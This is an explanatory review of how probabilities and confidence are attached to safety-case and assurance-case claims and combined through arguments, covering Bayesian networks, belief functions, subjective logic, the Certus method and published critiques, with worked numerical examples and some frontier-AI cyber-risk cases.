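# Attaching probabilities to safety-case claims, and how those probabilities are combined

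## What a safety case claims, and what a probability attached to it would mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy or license the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it before it goes to the decision-makers, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving. By 2024, academics, governments and AI developers had also begun to consider them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers arguments about security, availability and other properties as well as safety, and follows the same logic.

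*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively, and safety cases took hold in response. A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument also has to be about an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" describes a process, and the developer still has to explain why passing those tests means that the system is safe enough.

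*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists healthcare and high-rise building among the sectors that use safety cases today. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. Some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

### The parts of a safety case

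A small example helps here. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with a case about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. Its top claim, the conclusion of the whole argument, rests on two subclaims. With one condition added to make the step complete, it looks like this:

- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
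- Subclaim: the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Subclaim: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
- Side-claim: conventional and novel attacks, so defined, cover every kind of cyber risk that deployment could bring.

This is an "inability" argument, meant to show that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Barrett and colleagues thought such an argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025 and expected more capable models to need stronger arguments.

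The side-claim is easy to overlook. Both subclaims could be true and the top claim still false if deployment brought another kind of cyber risk, such as the system itself leaking confidential data. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives a simpler example from aviation. An engineer who argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them must also assume that the aircraft has no other modes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a side-claim is logically no different from the subclaims beside it, since the step needs all of them to be true. A side-claim therefore needs its own support, and any doubt about it is also a doubt about the claim above.

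The evidence in a safety case comes at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues add hypothetical detail to the subclaim about novel attacks, arguing in part that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three lower subclaims, about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and emergency shutdown, support that figure, and a side-claim states that these activities follow one another without delay. The evidence for the shutdown subclaim is that the developer has successfully tested its emergency protocol. The argument stops there, at what engineers call a leaf, a point that rests directly on evidence or an assumption.

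Even this leaf has a side-claim, that the test represented real-world conditions. Barrett and colleagues then raise a defeater against it, which is a specific reason why some part of the argument might be wrong. Their example is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. People are tempted to use numbers to express how much this defeater should reduce belief in the seven-day limit and in the top claim several steps above it.

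### What kind of probability this is

A probability can be an observed frequency, such as a valve sticking 3 times in 10,000 operations, or a subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The claim that deploying a particular AI system poses no unacceptable risk concerns a single deployment, which nobody can repeat a thousand times to count the outcomes. A probability attached to that claim therefore has to be subjective, though the assessor may use frequencies to estimate it. Confidence here means an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true.

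Barrett and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If her past forecasts of sun were wrong one time in twenty, and that record is a fair guide to the future, she can say she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process, and it would make sense even if the forecast itself were a probability. The comparison only partly fits safety cases, because the forecaster finds out every day whether she was right. Someone who writes safety cases may write only a few in a career, about systems that differ from one another, and the failures that matter most are rare, so there is seldom a comparable record for checking their 95%.

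Barrett and colleagues treat confidence as the degree of belief in the top claim, but they also describe it as the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. These two probabilities can differ, because a system may be safe even when the case for it is poor. An assessor with other grounds for trusting the system could reasonably give the claim a high probability and the argument a low one.

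Conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, expresses the effect of evidence. Before the shutdown test, an assessor might put the chance that the protocol works at 70%, her prior probability. After a successful test, she might raise it to 90%, her posterior probability, written P(claim | evidence). The size of the increase depends on exactly what the evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, imagine a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether each test result is correct, whose soundness rests on extensive validation against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, the old validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed ones.

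Two claims are independent when learning the truth about one would not alter the probability of the other. For independent claims, the probability that both are true is the product of their probabilities, so two claims at 90% each give 81%. If the claims stand or fall together, the answer is 90%. Claims that look separate on the page often share a foundation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software tasks that must not interfere with one another, where one subclaim says that the tasks are separated in time and another that they are separated in memory. Logically these are distinct, yet the same operating-system kernel may enforce both, and one flaw in the kernel could undo both. In the cyber example the two subclaims might rest on the same set of capability tests, and if those tests underestimate the model, both subclaims are in trouble at once. (The standard propagation rules,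 the formulas that carry confidence up an argument, differ in what they assume about this.)

### Confidence that there are no faults, and a low rate of failure

A probability can describe two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, so nobody can say how a fair die will land, however much they know about the die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a gambler does not know whether a die is loaded, and it would vanish with better information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that safety cases have to handle both, and that some theories connect them, for instance by linking the probability that a system is free of faults to its reliability in use.

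Confidence in a claim is easy to confuse with a probability stated within the claim when the numbers look alike. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults with claiming that its reliability, as regards critical failures, is better than 99.9%. The first is a degree of belief about a yes-or-no fact, while the second is a claim that the system's probability of critical failure is below 0.1%.

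Being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical fault is different from knowing that its failure rate is below 0.1%, and neither implies the other. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two controllers that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Controller A comes from a catalogue of 1,000 designs. She knows that 999 of them are flawless and that one fails every time, but she doesn't know which. She is therefore 99.9% confident that A has no critical fault, but its failure rate is either zero or 100%, and she cannot rule out 100%. Controller B has a known critical fault that makes it fail in one emergency in 10,000. Its failure rate is 0.01%, well below 0.1%, but her confidence that it has no critical fault is zero.

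There is a natural objection: from where the engineer stands, the chance that A fails in the next emergency is exactly 0.1%, so surely the confidence figure does limit the probability of failure. In one sense it does. Bloomfield and Rushby give the relation as

probability of failure on a demand = (probability of failure if faulty) × (1 − confidence that there is no fault)

where a "demand" is an occasion on which the system has to act. With 99.9% confidence the result cannot exceed 0.1%. But this is an average over the engineer's ignorance. No controller in the catalogue actually fails one time in a thousand, and repeated use brings out the difference. On a single demand B is ten times less likely to fail than A. Over 10,000 demands A still has a 99.9% chance of never failing, because the one bad design would have shown itself at the first emergency, while B's chance of getting through is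 about 37%. The order reverses after roughly ten demands. Someone who hears only "99.9%", without knowing which kind of statement it belongs to, cannot work out which controller to buy.

### Three places where a probability can stand

A safety-case claim can itself contain a probability, called an internal probability, which the case has to support with evidence like any other part of the claim. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a frontier AI safety case that defines unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Including a probability also lets a developer make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer could claim with rather low confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or could claim, perhaps with more confidence, only that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more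 than some percentage.

An indirect probability is one that the author infers from compliance with a standard. The usual example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set several levels of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, under the associated regulations, software developed to the highest level is suitable where the probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion per demand, usually an hour of flight, and that Level D suffices for one in a thousand. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so the developer does not establish the one-in-a-billion figure by running the software and counting failures.

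Experience is the main reason to trust the inference. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. He also noted that DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, which makes it hard to know how far the record applies to new kinds of system. The inference could not be made for frontier AI in early 2025, when Barrett and colleagues found no standard that tied a given amount of assurance work to a given level of risk.

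The remaining possibility is an external probability, which an assessor assigns to a claim from outside the argument, as in "I am 95% confident that the top claim is true." She may form it as an overall judgment or calculate it from her confidence in each leaf. Bloomfield and Rushby expect external figures to be much more approximate than internal ones, because the calculation uses generic rules that take no account of the particular system. Internal and external probabilities are not interchangeable, but they can occur together. For example, an assessor might be 95% confident that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year.

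### How sure is the author?

Suppose a board of directors reads a safety case claiming that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". The claim is either true or false, but its author cannot be certain of it because, as Rushby notes, developers have finite resources to explore potentially infinite spaces of circumstances and failures. Two safety cases could make the same top claim, one after a year of thorough testing and the other after a hurried week, so the board also needs to know how sure the author is. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), standard guidance from the British professional network for safety-critical systems, lists the confidence in a system's performance, and the justification for how much confidence is enough, among the things a case should communicate.

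Whether the answer should be a probability is where specialists part ways, and four views are worth separating.

One view is that confidence is a probability, and that an assessor can calculate it for the top claim from judgments about the evidence below. Its supporters have produced several methods and are still refining them. For example, *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates how much effort three of them require as arguments grow.

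A more sceptical view is that nobody has shown the calculated figures to be trustworthy. In a study that Barrett and colleagues quote, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby think an argument must first be logically sound, with valid steps and premises that assessors accept as true. They consider probability useful only after that, mainly for less critical systems, where it helps to balance effort against risk. They keep this order in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), where they recommend probabilistic assessment as an additional tool.

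When the aim is to establish a quantity such as reliability, they also endorse the fourth view, that the probability belongs inside the claim, where the author has to argue for it and a reviewer can challenge it.

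## The view that confidence is a probability and can be calculated

Supporters of calculation point out that somebody has to decide about a system whether or not anyone writes down a number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) write of "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Much of that uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so expert judgment will always play a part. Directors who approve a system have therefore already judged that their doubt is small enough, and giving a figure requires them to state how small it is.

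The usual alternative to a number is a word, and people interpret words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. In the decisions that led to the Bay of Pigs invasion, the American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure. If one reader takes the phrase to mean 30% and another 70%, they can agree on the wording without noticing that they disagree about the plan's chance of success.

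Bloomfield and Rushby balance this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, would hold up in the cold, while management relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. A supporter of calculation could fairly reply that those estimates left out the engineers' doubts, and that calculating confidence is meant to include them. That works only if the people supplying the numbers write their doubts down.

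A number can also go into a sum. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "chain of confidence" calculation, which allows for the chance that the safety argument itself is mistaken:

overall risk = (confidence × risk if the argument is right) + (doubt × risk if the argument is wrong)

Suppose an argument puts the yearly risk of a serious accident at one in a million. An assessor is 99% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand if it were wrong. The overall risk is then about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from her 1% doubt. Further work on the one-in-a-million figure would therefore reduce the overall risk by almost nothing. This would be hard to see if she had described her confidence only as "high".

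If confidence is expressed in numbers throughout an argument, an assessor can compare that argument with others. She can also run a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the top claim depends on it. Finally, she can use a stopping rule, described by Nešić (2021), in which she accepts a claim once the calculated belief in it passes a threshold she fixed beforehand, and otherwise asks for more information.

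Some supporters go further and claim that people reason so badly about complicated, uncertain evidence that a calculation will beat unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway (2016) critically reviewed twelve methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and traced this claim in two of them to a single paper by a computer scientist. The claim may well be true, but that is weak support for it.

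Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, finds the same three steps in most quantitative methods. The assessor first gives each leaf a value. She then sets parameters that describe how the supporting claims in each step of the argument bear on the claim above. Finally, an algorithm works upwards from the leaves to the top claim. The methods differ in the kind of value they give a claim and in the mathematics of the steps.

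### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly influences. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Given new evidence about one quantity, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others across the whole diagram.

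The tables grow quickly. A claim with ten supporting claims, each true or false, needs 1,024 entries. Hobbs and Lloyd, who applied Bayesian networks to a real assurance case, use formulas that fill in the table from a handful of judgments. Where a claim needs all of its supports, the formula is the "noisy-AND":

belief in the claim = (1 − k) × (1 − w) for each support that is false

Here k, the leakage, is the doubt that would remain even if every support were true. Each support has its own weight w, which measures how much its failure would weaken the claim.

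Diemert works an example about the weather. The claim is that the temperature will drop below freezing overnight, and it rests on historical records and a predictive model. He sets the leakage at 0.2, the weight of the records at 0.3 and the weight of the model at 0.8. Losing the records therefore multiplies belief by 0.7, and losing the model multiplies it by 0.2. He is 70% sure of the records and 90% sure of the model, which leaves four cases:

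| Records good? | Model good? | Probability of this case | Belief in the claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.504 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.151 |
| Yes | No | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| No | No | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The contributions add up to a calculated confidence of 0.67 in the claim. Removing all doubt about the records would raise it to about 0.74, removing all doubt about the model would raise it to 0.73, and removing the leakage would raise it to 0.84. A forecaster who wants the largest improvement should therefore work on the inference from the evidence to the claim before she collects more evidence, even though the records look like the weakest part at 70%.

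Denney, Pai and Habli also build a network that roughly mirrors the safety argument, but they rate each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". Each claim has a spread of probability over the five grades, which the method calculates as a weighted average of confidence in the items below it. In their example, confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof. The spread distinguishes a claim whose grade is fairly certain to be "medium" from one that could have any of the five grades.

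However, a network that only copies the shape of the argument misses the main advantage of the technique. Diemert's calculation multiplies 0.7 by 0.9 as if the records and the model were independent, although the modellers may well have built the model from the same records. Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection to Denney, Pai and Habli, who generate their network automatically. An assurance argument does not record how its subclaims depend on one another, so no program can derive the dependencies from it, and someone who understands the system has to add them.

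### What passing the tests adds

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with the dependencies drawn in. The question is whether a piece of software is correct, given that it passed its tests. The software and the test oracle, which judges the results, both derive from the same specification. If the specification is wrong, the software may be wrong and the oracle may fail to notice. Their inputs are:

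- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The software is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it isn't.

Another table gives the chance of passing the tests for each combination of correct or incorrect software and good or bad oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby ran the network in a commercial program and found that correct software passes with probability 98.53% and incorrect software with probability 33.07%. If the software passes, it is correct with probability 99.49%.

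That last figure looks like a strong endorsement of the tests until one works out the confidence before any testing:

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 98.51%

The tests raised confidence by less than one percentage point, to 99.49%. Nearly all of that confidence came from the assumption that developers with a good specification almost always write correct software. The tests did cut the doubt by about two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.51%. Correct software is roughly three times as likely to pass as incorrect software, so a pass roughly triples the odds that the software is correct, whatever the odds were before. Someone who started at 50% and accepted the same two pass rates would reach only 75%. Two people can therefore agree about the tests and still have very different levels of confidence, and a reader who sees only "99.49%" cannot tell how much of it came from the tests.

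A failed test is no more decisive, because the software in this model still has a 59.21% probability of being correct after a failure. Errors in the oracle often cause these failures.

The published example contains an error. In the table that Bloomfield and Rushby print, incorrect software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one. Its overall pass rate must lie between those two figures, so the reported 33.07% cannot come from that table. The printed entries give a pass rate of about 14% for incorrect software and 97% for correct software, with 99.8% confidence after a pass. The reported results agree with one another and with the 98.51% starting point, so Bloomfield and Rushby may have run the program with different entries. Errors in such a model are hard to spot from its output, since the reported 99.49% and the recalculated 99.8% seem equally reasonable.

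Bloomfield and Rushby then use the network to look for an improvement. The oracle has a strong effect on the test result, but nobody has checked it, and it is hard to check directly. They suggest assessing the specification first, to see whether tests derived from it would reveal its errors. In the extended model, a correct specification gets a high rating for testability 95% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. A correct specification with a high rating yields a correct oracle 99% of the time, against 70% with a low rating. If the developers go on to testing only after a high rating, the results change as follows:

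| | Tests alone | Tests after a high testability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Software is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Software is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

A high rating by itself raises confidence in the software only slightly, from 98.51% to 98.90% by Bayes' theorem. The rating is useful because it makes the tests more discriminating, so that a pass now multiplies the odds by more than seven. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may lie behind parts of the DO-178C guidelines, which ask developers of the most critical software to ensure, among other things, that each low-level requirement can be verified.

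They admit that their numbers were "plucked from the air" and are not realistic. They think the exercise is useful because filling in the tables makes people think about how the subclaims depend on one another, and because those relationships matter more than the values. That is a good reason to build such a network, but it is more modest than the original promise of a trustworthy probability for the top claim.

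### Does a second line of evidence always help?

A common way to strengthen a safety claim is to argue for it twice, on different grounds. If each argument alone gives 90% confidence and their doubts are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%, and confidence rises to 99%. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, urge scepticism about such calculations. Engineers who built systems with duplicate components had already learned that independence is very hard to achieve, and Littlewood and Wright suspected that the same might be true of arguments.

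Their example is a safety system that must fail less than once in a thousand demands. The argument has two legs, operational testing and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. The legs support different claims, since testing yields a failure rate while a successful proof suggests that a whole class of faults is absent. They also share a weakness, because someone who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the test oracle too.

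Littlewood and Wright modelled this as a Bayesian network with six variables and concentrated on the best outcome, in which the tests reveal no failures and the proof succeeds. This case matters most in practice because in the British nuclear industry, for instance, any failure in testing would be unacceptable. They kept the expert's beliefs as twelve parameters, rather than using one set of numbers, and worked with the algebra to see when and why a second leg helps.

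In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the expert's doubt to a third of its earlier level. But they found that an entirely supportive second leg can sometimes leave her less confident than she was with the first leg alone.

An invented example shows how a successful proof can lower confidence that a system is safe. After the system passes its tests, an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the specification is sound and a 10% chance that it is too lax. She is 99% sure that the system is safe if the specification is sound, but only 50% sure if it is lax, so her overall confidence is 94.1%. A second team then proves that the system meets the specification. If the specification is sound and demanding, she expects such a proof to succeed for 30% of safe systems and no unsafe ones. If it is lax, she expects the proof to succeed for 90% of safe and unsafe systems alike.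 The successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is lax from 10% to 25%, and her confidence in safety falls to 87.4%.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts judging real systems hold beliefs that produce this effect. Their result still shows that more supporting evidence does not always mean more confidence. It also makes a fair case for formal calculation, since few people would notice the effect unaided.

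### Belief functions: leaving some belief uncommitted

An assessor can give a probability of 50% because she has strong evidence on both sides or because she has no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting her leave part of her belief uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with the example of noisy sensors monitoring a signal light. An observer might assign 0.5 of her belief to "red", 0.2 to "yellow", 0.2 to "red or yellow" and 0.1 to "any of the three colours". Her belief in red is 0.5, the amount that directly supports it. The plausibility of red is 0.8, which is one minus her belief of 0.2 in "yellow or green". She therefore has a range from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of a single probability, and the width of the range reflects how much uncertainty remains after the sensor readings.

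Ayoub and colleagues apply this to safety arguments. For each item of evidence, the assessor states how far it is sufficient, how far it is insufficient, and how much remains uncertain. They hope that asking about insufficiency will counteract confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only what supports one's view, but they offer no experiment showing that it does.

One claim in their example is that the probability of a hazard is below one in a million. Two items support it: a fault tree analysis, which traces how smaller failures could combine into the hazard, and a set of test results. The assessor rates the analysis 0.7 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.2 uncertain, and she rates the tests 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The calculation then goes as follows:

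1. Multiply the ratings in pairs and add up the pairs that favour sufficiency, counting an uncertain rating as no objection: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.
2. Add up the pairs that contradict each other: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19.
3. Discard the contradictory pairs and rescale what is left: 0.66 ÷ 0.81 = 0.815.

The combined rating is 0.815 sufficient, 0.111 insufficient and 0.074 uncertain, so two middling items make a stronger case together than either does alone. For claims about separate hazards, Ayoub and colleagues use a weighted average instead. In Graydon and Holloway's reworking of the example, adding a second hazard rated 0.8 sufficient brings the top claim to 0.807. They also built variants of the example in which the method gives implausible answers. The pairwise multiplication assumes that the items of evidence are independent, and Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge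 that safety arguments often violate that assumption.

Cyra and Górski's method lets the assessor use words instead of numbers. She picks one phrase for how acceptable a claim is and another for how confident she is in that decision, and the method converts the phrases into values for belief and plausibility. It has four formulas for combining these values. The choice of formula depends, for example, on whether the supporting claims cover different parts of the conclusion or provide alternative arguments for it.

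Unlike most proponents, Cyra and Górski also ran an experiment. Thirty-one master's students, in three groups, judged how strongly given premises supported given conclusions. When a student judged the same conclusion twice, the two answers typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 steps on the scale, depending on the kind of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps, so they were about as close to the students' answers as the students' repeated answers were to each other. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but note that Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to calibrate and assess the method, and do not say how they guarded against the overlap. The students may also have judged the arguments wrongly, so agreement with them does not show that the method is accurate.

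### Subjective logic

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ayoub and colleagues do something similar, but in subjective logic each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible value of an unknown probability is. Under the usual conversion, complete uncertainty gives a flat line, meaning that every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. An opinion with 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty gives a narrow hump, mostly between 40% and 60%. Both curves have an average of 50%, so a method that kept only the average would treat them alike.

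Duan and colleagues use these curves to combine opinions about subclaims into an opinion about the claim they support. If a claim needs two independent subclaims, each with belief 0.9, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.1, the belief that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as with ordinary probabilities. Disbelief stays at zero, and the remaining 0.19 is all uncertainty. An assessor can see that she has no evidence against the claim and that further work might remove the uncertainty, whereas if the 0.19 were disbelief, she would have to change the system.

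In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) argue that every quantitative method omits the strength of the knowledge behind its inputs. Two assessors might both enter 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, one after a month of study and the other after a glance, and the calculation would treat them identically. Hafver and colleagues prefer to mark each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if either the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy, or the claim is treated as an assumption that somebody can reliably control. They have not yet tested the approach on real cases, and it gives up one of the main reasons for wanting numbers, the ability to compare two uncertain claims.

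### A method that starts from words

Researchers have continued to develop ways to calculate confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report proposes new rules that vary with the kind of argument step. Diemert's dissertation introduces Certus, a method meant to combine the convenience of describing confidence in words with the rigor of calculating it.

Diemert interviewed practitioners before designing Certus and concluded that people should be able to interpret a method's results and understand how it produces them. In Certus, an assessor writes something like "I have very high belief that this claim is true". The method represents the phrase as a fuzzy set, which is a set that a value can partly belong to. A given strength of belief might count mostly as "high" and to some extent as "very high". This avoids the false precision of entering a number such as 0.93. Certus includes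 a small programming language for describing how belief moves up each step of the argument.

Certus also allows for defeaters, which Diemert says earlier quantitative methods could not account for. An assessor can also make her belief depend on live data, so that confidence in a claim drops if a performance indicator crosses a limit once the system is in service. Most older methods produce a figure for a single moment, usually just before deployment.

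Diemert evaluated Certus through analyses of its stability, sensitivity, scalability and expressiveness, and one case study. These help show whether the method behaves sensibly as arguments grow and inputs change. It would take a record of many systems and their outcomes to find out whether claims rated "very high belief" turn out to be true more often than claims rated "high belief".

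## The view that calculated confidence has not been shown to be trustworthy

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a way of calculating confidence. Their 2016 review, which also appeared as a journal paper in 2017, covers twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach such as subjective logic, and one takes weighted averages. Most of the proponents suggest that the calculated confidence could help decide whether a system is safe enough to put into service.

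Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that the results are good enough for that purpose and found mostly illustrations. Typically the proponents had applied their method to a fragment of an argument, obtained a plausible figure and did not test it further. Only two of the twelve groups had collected any data on accuracy. Cyra and Górski did so in their experiment on students. Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts and then asked whether their method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Thirteen agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. However, people tend to be polite about a presentation they have just watched, and these experts had no data with which to judge the method's accuracy.

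Other proponents appealed to the underlying mathematics. Nair and colleagues, for instance, pointed out that their rule satisfies several sensible conditions, such as giving a conclusion the grade "high" whenever all of its premises have that grade. But taking the weaker of two premises, or their average, would satisfy the same conditions and give different answers, so the conditions can't show which answer is right. Graydon and Holloway doubt that using probability theory in these ways gives trustworthy figures, though they don't dispute the theory itself.

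To test the methods, they tried to reproduce each published example and then altered it, keeping the original weights and formulas where they could. This made it harder for a proponent to blame a bad result on poorly chosen weights. They got implausible results from nine of the twelve methods. The other three had no worked example that they could both reproduce and sensibly vary.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied to these counterexamples in 2025, mainly to show that their new method avoids them. Some of their replies are more convincing than others.

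### One bad proof among twenty-one hazards

In Ayoub and colleagues' method, the rating for the top claim, "all identified hazards have been dealt with", is the average of the ratings for the separate hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended the original two-hazard example to twenty-one. For each of twenty hazards, a formal proof rated 0.8 sufficient shows that the design has eliminated the hazard. The last hazard has a rating of 0.815, so the top claim's rating is 0.801.

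Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so that the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. Its rating falls to 0.05 sufficient and 0.9 insufficient. The rating for the top claim becomes:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.765

The top claim is that *all* the hazards have been dealt with, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of its parts. One hazard has lost nearly all of its support, yet the overall figure has hardly changed. Ayoub and colleagues set no exact pass mark, but they compare sufficiency with uncertainty. Uncertainty here is only 0.096, so the argument still looks acceptable.

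Graydon and Holloway found this kind of masking in six of the twelve methods. In their variant of an example by Duan and colleagues, a formal proof gives 0.95 belief that some software is correct, while a failed test gives 0.95 disbelief. Combining the two gives 0.49 belief and 0.49 disbelief. Adding a code inspection that finds nothing wrong, and deserves only 0.6 belief, raises the combined belief to 0.51. Engineers should find out why the test failed, since the cause might be a wrong compiler setting, which neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal. They could neglect to do so if the overall figure looks respectable.

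Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is a cause for concern and concede that their own new rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that they never score such an argument, because they require soundness first and nobody would accept a subclaim with such poor support as true. The assessors would have to repair the argument before calculating anything.

This deals with a subclaim at 5%, but it helps less with one at 60%. Suppose nineteen subclaims have 95% confidence and the twentieth has 60%. An assessor who accepts the twentieth as true gets an average of 93.25%, compared with 95% if it were as strong as the others. Her colleague also puts the twentieth at 60% but won't accept it as true, so he gets no figure. They agree about every probability in the argument, and they can't use the calculation to decide which of them is right.

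Bloomfield and Rushby say that probabilities are useful in just this situation, because they expose subclaims that are true but weakly supported, which a yes-or-no judgement would miss. The 60% that the assessor writes beside the subclaim does expose the weak support, but a reader who saw only the 93.25% at the top would miss it.

So the reply shifts much of the burden to a yes-or-no judgement of soundness. That may be an improvement, since someone then has to examine every step. But people can make that judgement badly too, and the reply includes no experimental evidence that assessors reject the subclaims they should.

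### Cutting a subclaim into ten

In three of the methods, the result also depends on how finely the safety case divides the hazards. Yamamoto's method rates each claim from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied") and averages the ratings. Graydon and Holloway imagine a system with ten hazards, nine rated 2 and one rated −1 because the responsible engineer thinks it probably isn't under control. The average is 1.7. Averaging this with a rating of 2 for the completeness of the hazard list gives 1.85, which is close to "strongly satisfied". If the safety case had listed the nine well-controlled hazards as one, the same steps would have given 1.25, or only "satisfied", for the same system and evidence.

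Their matching example for Ayoub and colleagues' method seems to contain an error. When they merge nineteen of the twenty-one hazards into one, their table puts the top claim at 0.079, and they conclude that merging makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. Their printed formula gives (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 3 = 0.555. That is still well below 0.765, so merging does matter, but the argument would probably pass the comparison with uncertainty.

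Bloomfield and Rushby restate the objection with simpler numbers. In their example, a claim has two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

They consider this contrived. They say an argument of this type should divide naturally into parts, which leaves the author little freedom to choose the number. Where the author does have a choice, confidence in each part will adjust to the number of parts. If engineers divide a test campaign into ten, for example, each small campaign deserves less confidence than the whole, and the average won't change wildly.

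This is hard to accept. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall to 74.75%. But if the ten parts together amount to the original subclaim, the original is true only when all ten are, so each part must be at least as probable as the original. Someone who is 95% sure that a system copes with ten kinds of emergency can't be only 75% sure that it copes with the first kind. The test campaign is different because the engineers have divided the evidence, not the claim. A tenth of the tests gives weaker support to the same claim, but it doesn't follow that confidence falls when the author divides the claim and keeps all the evidence.

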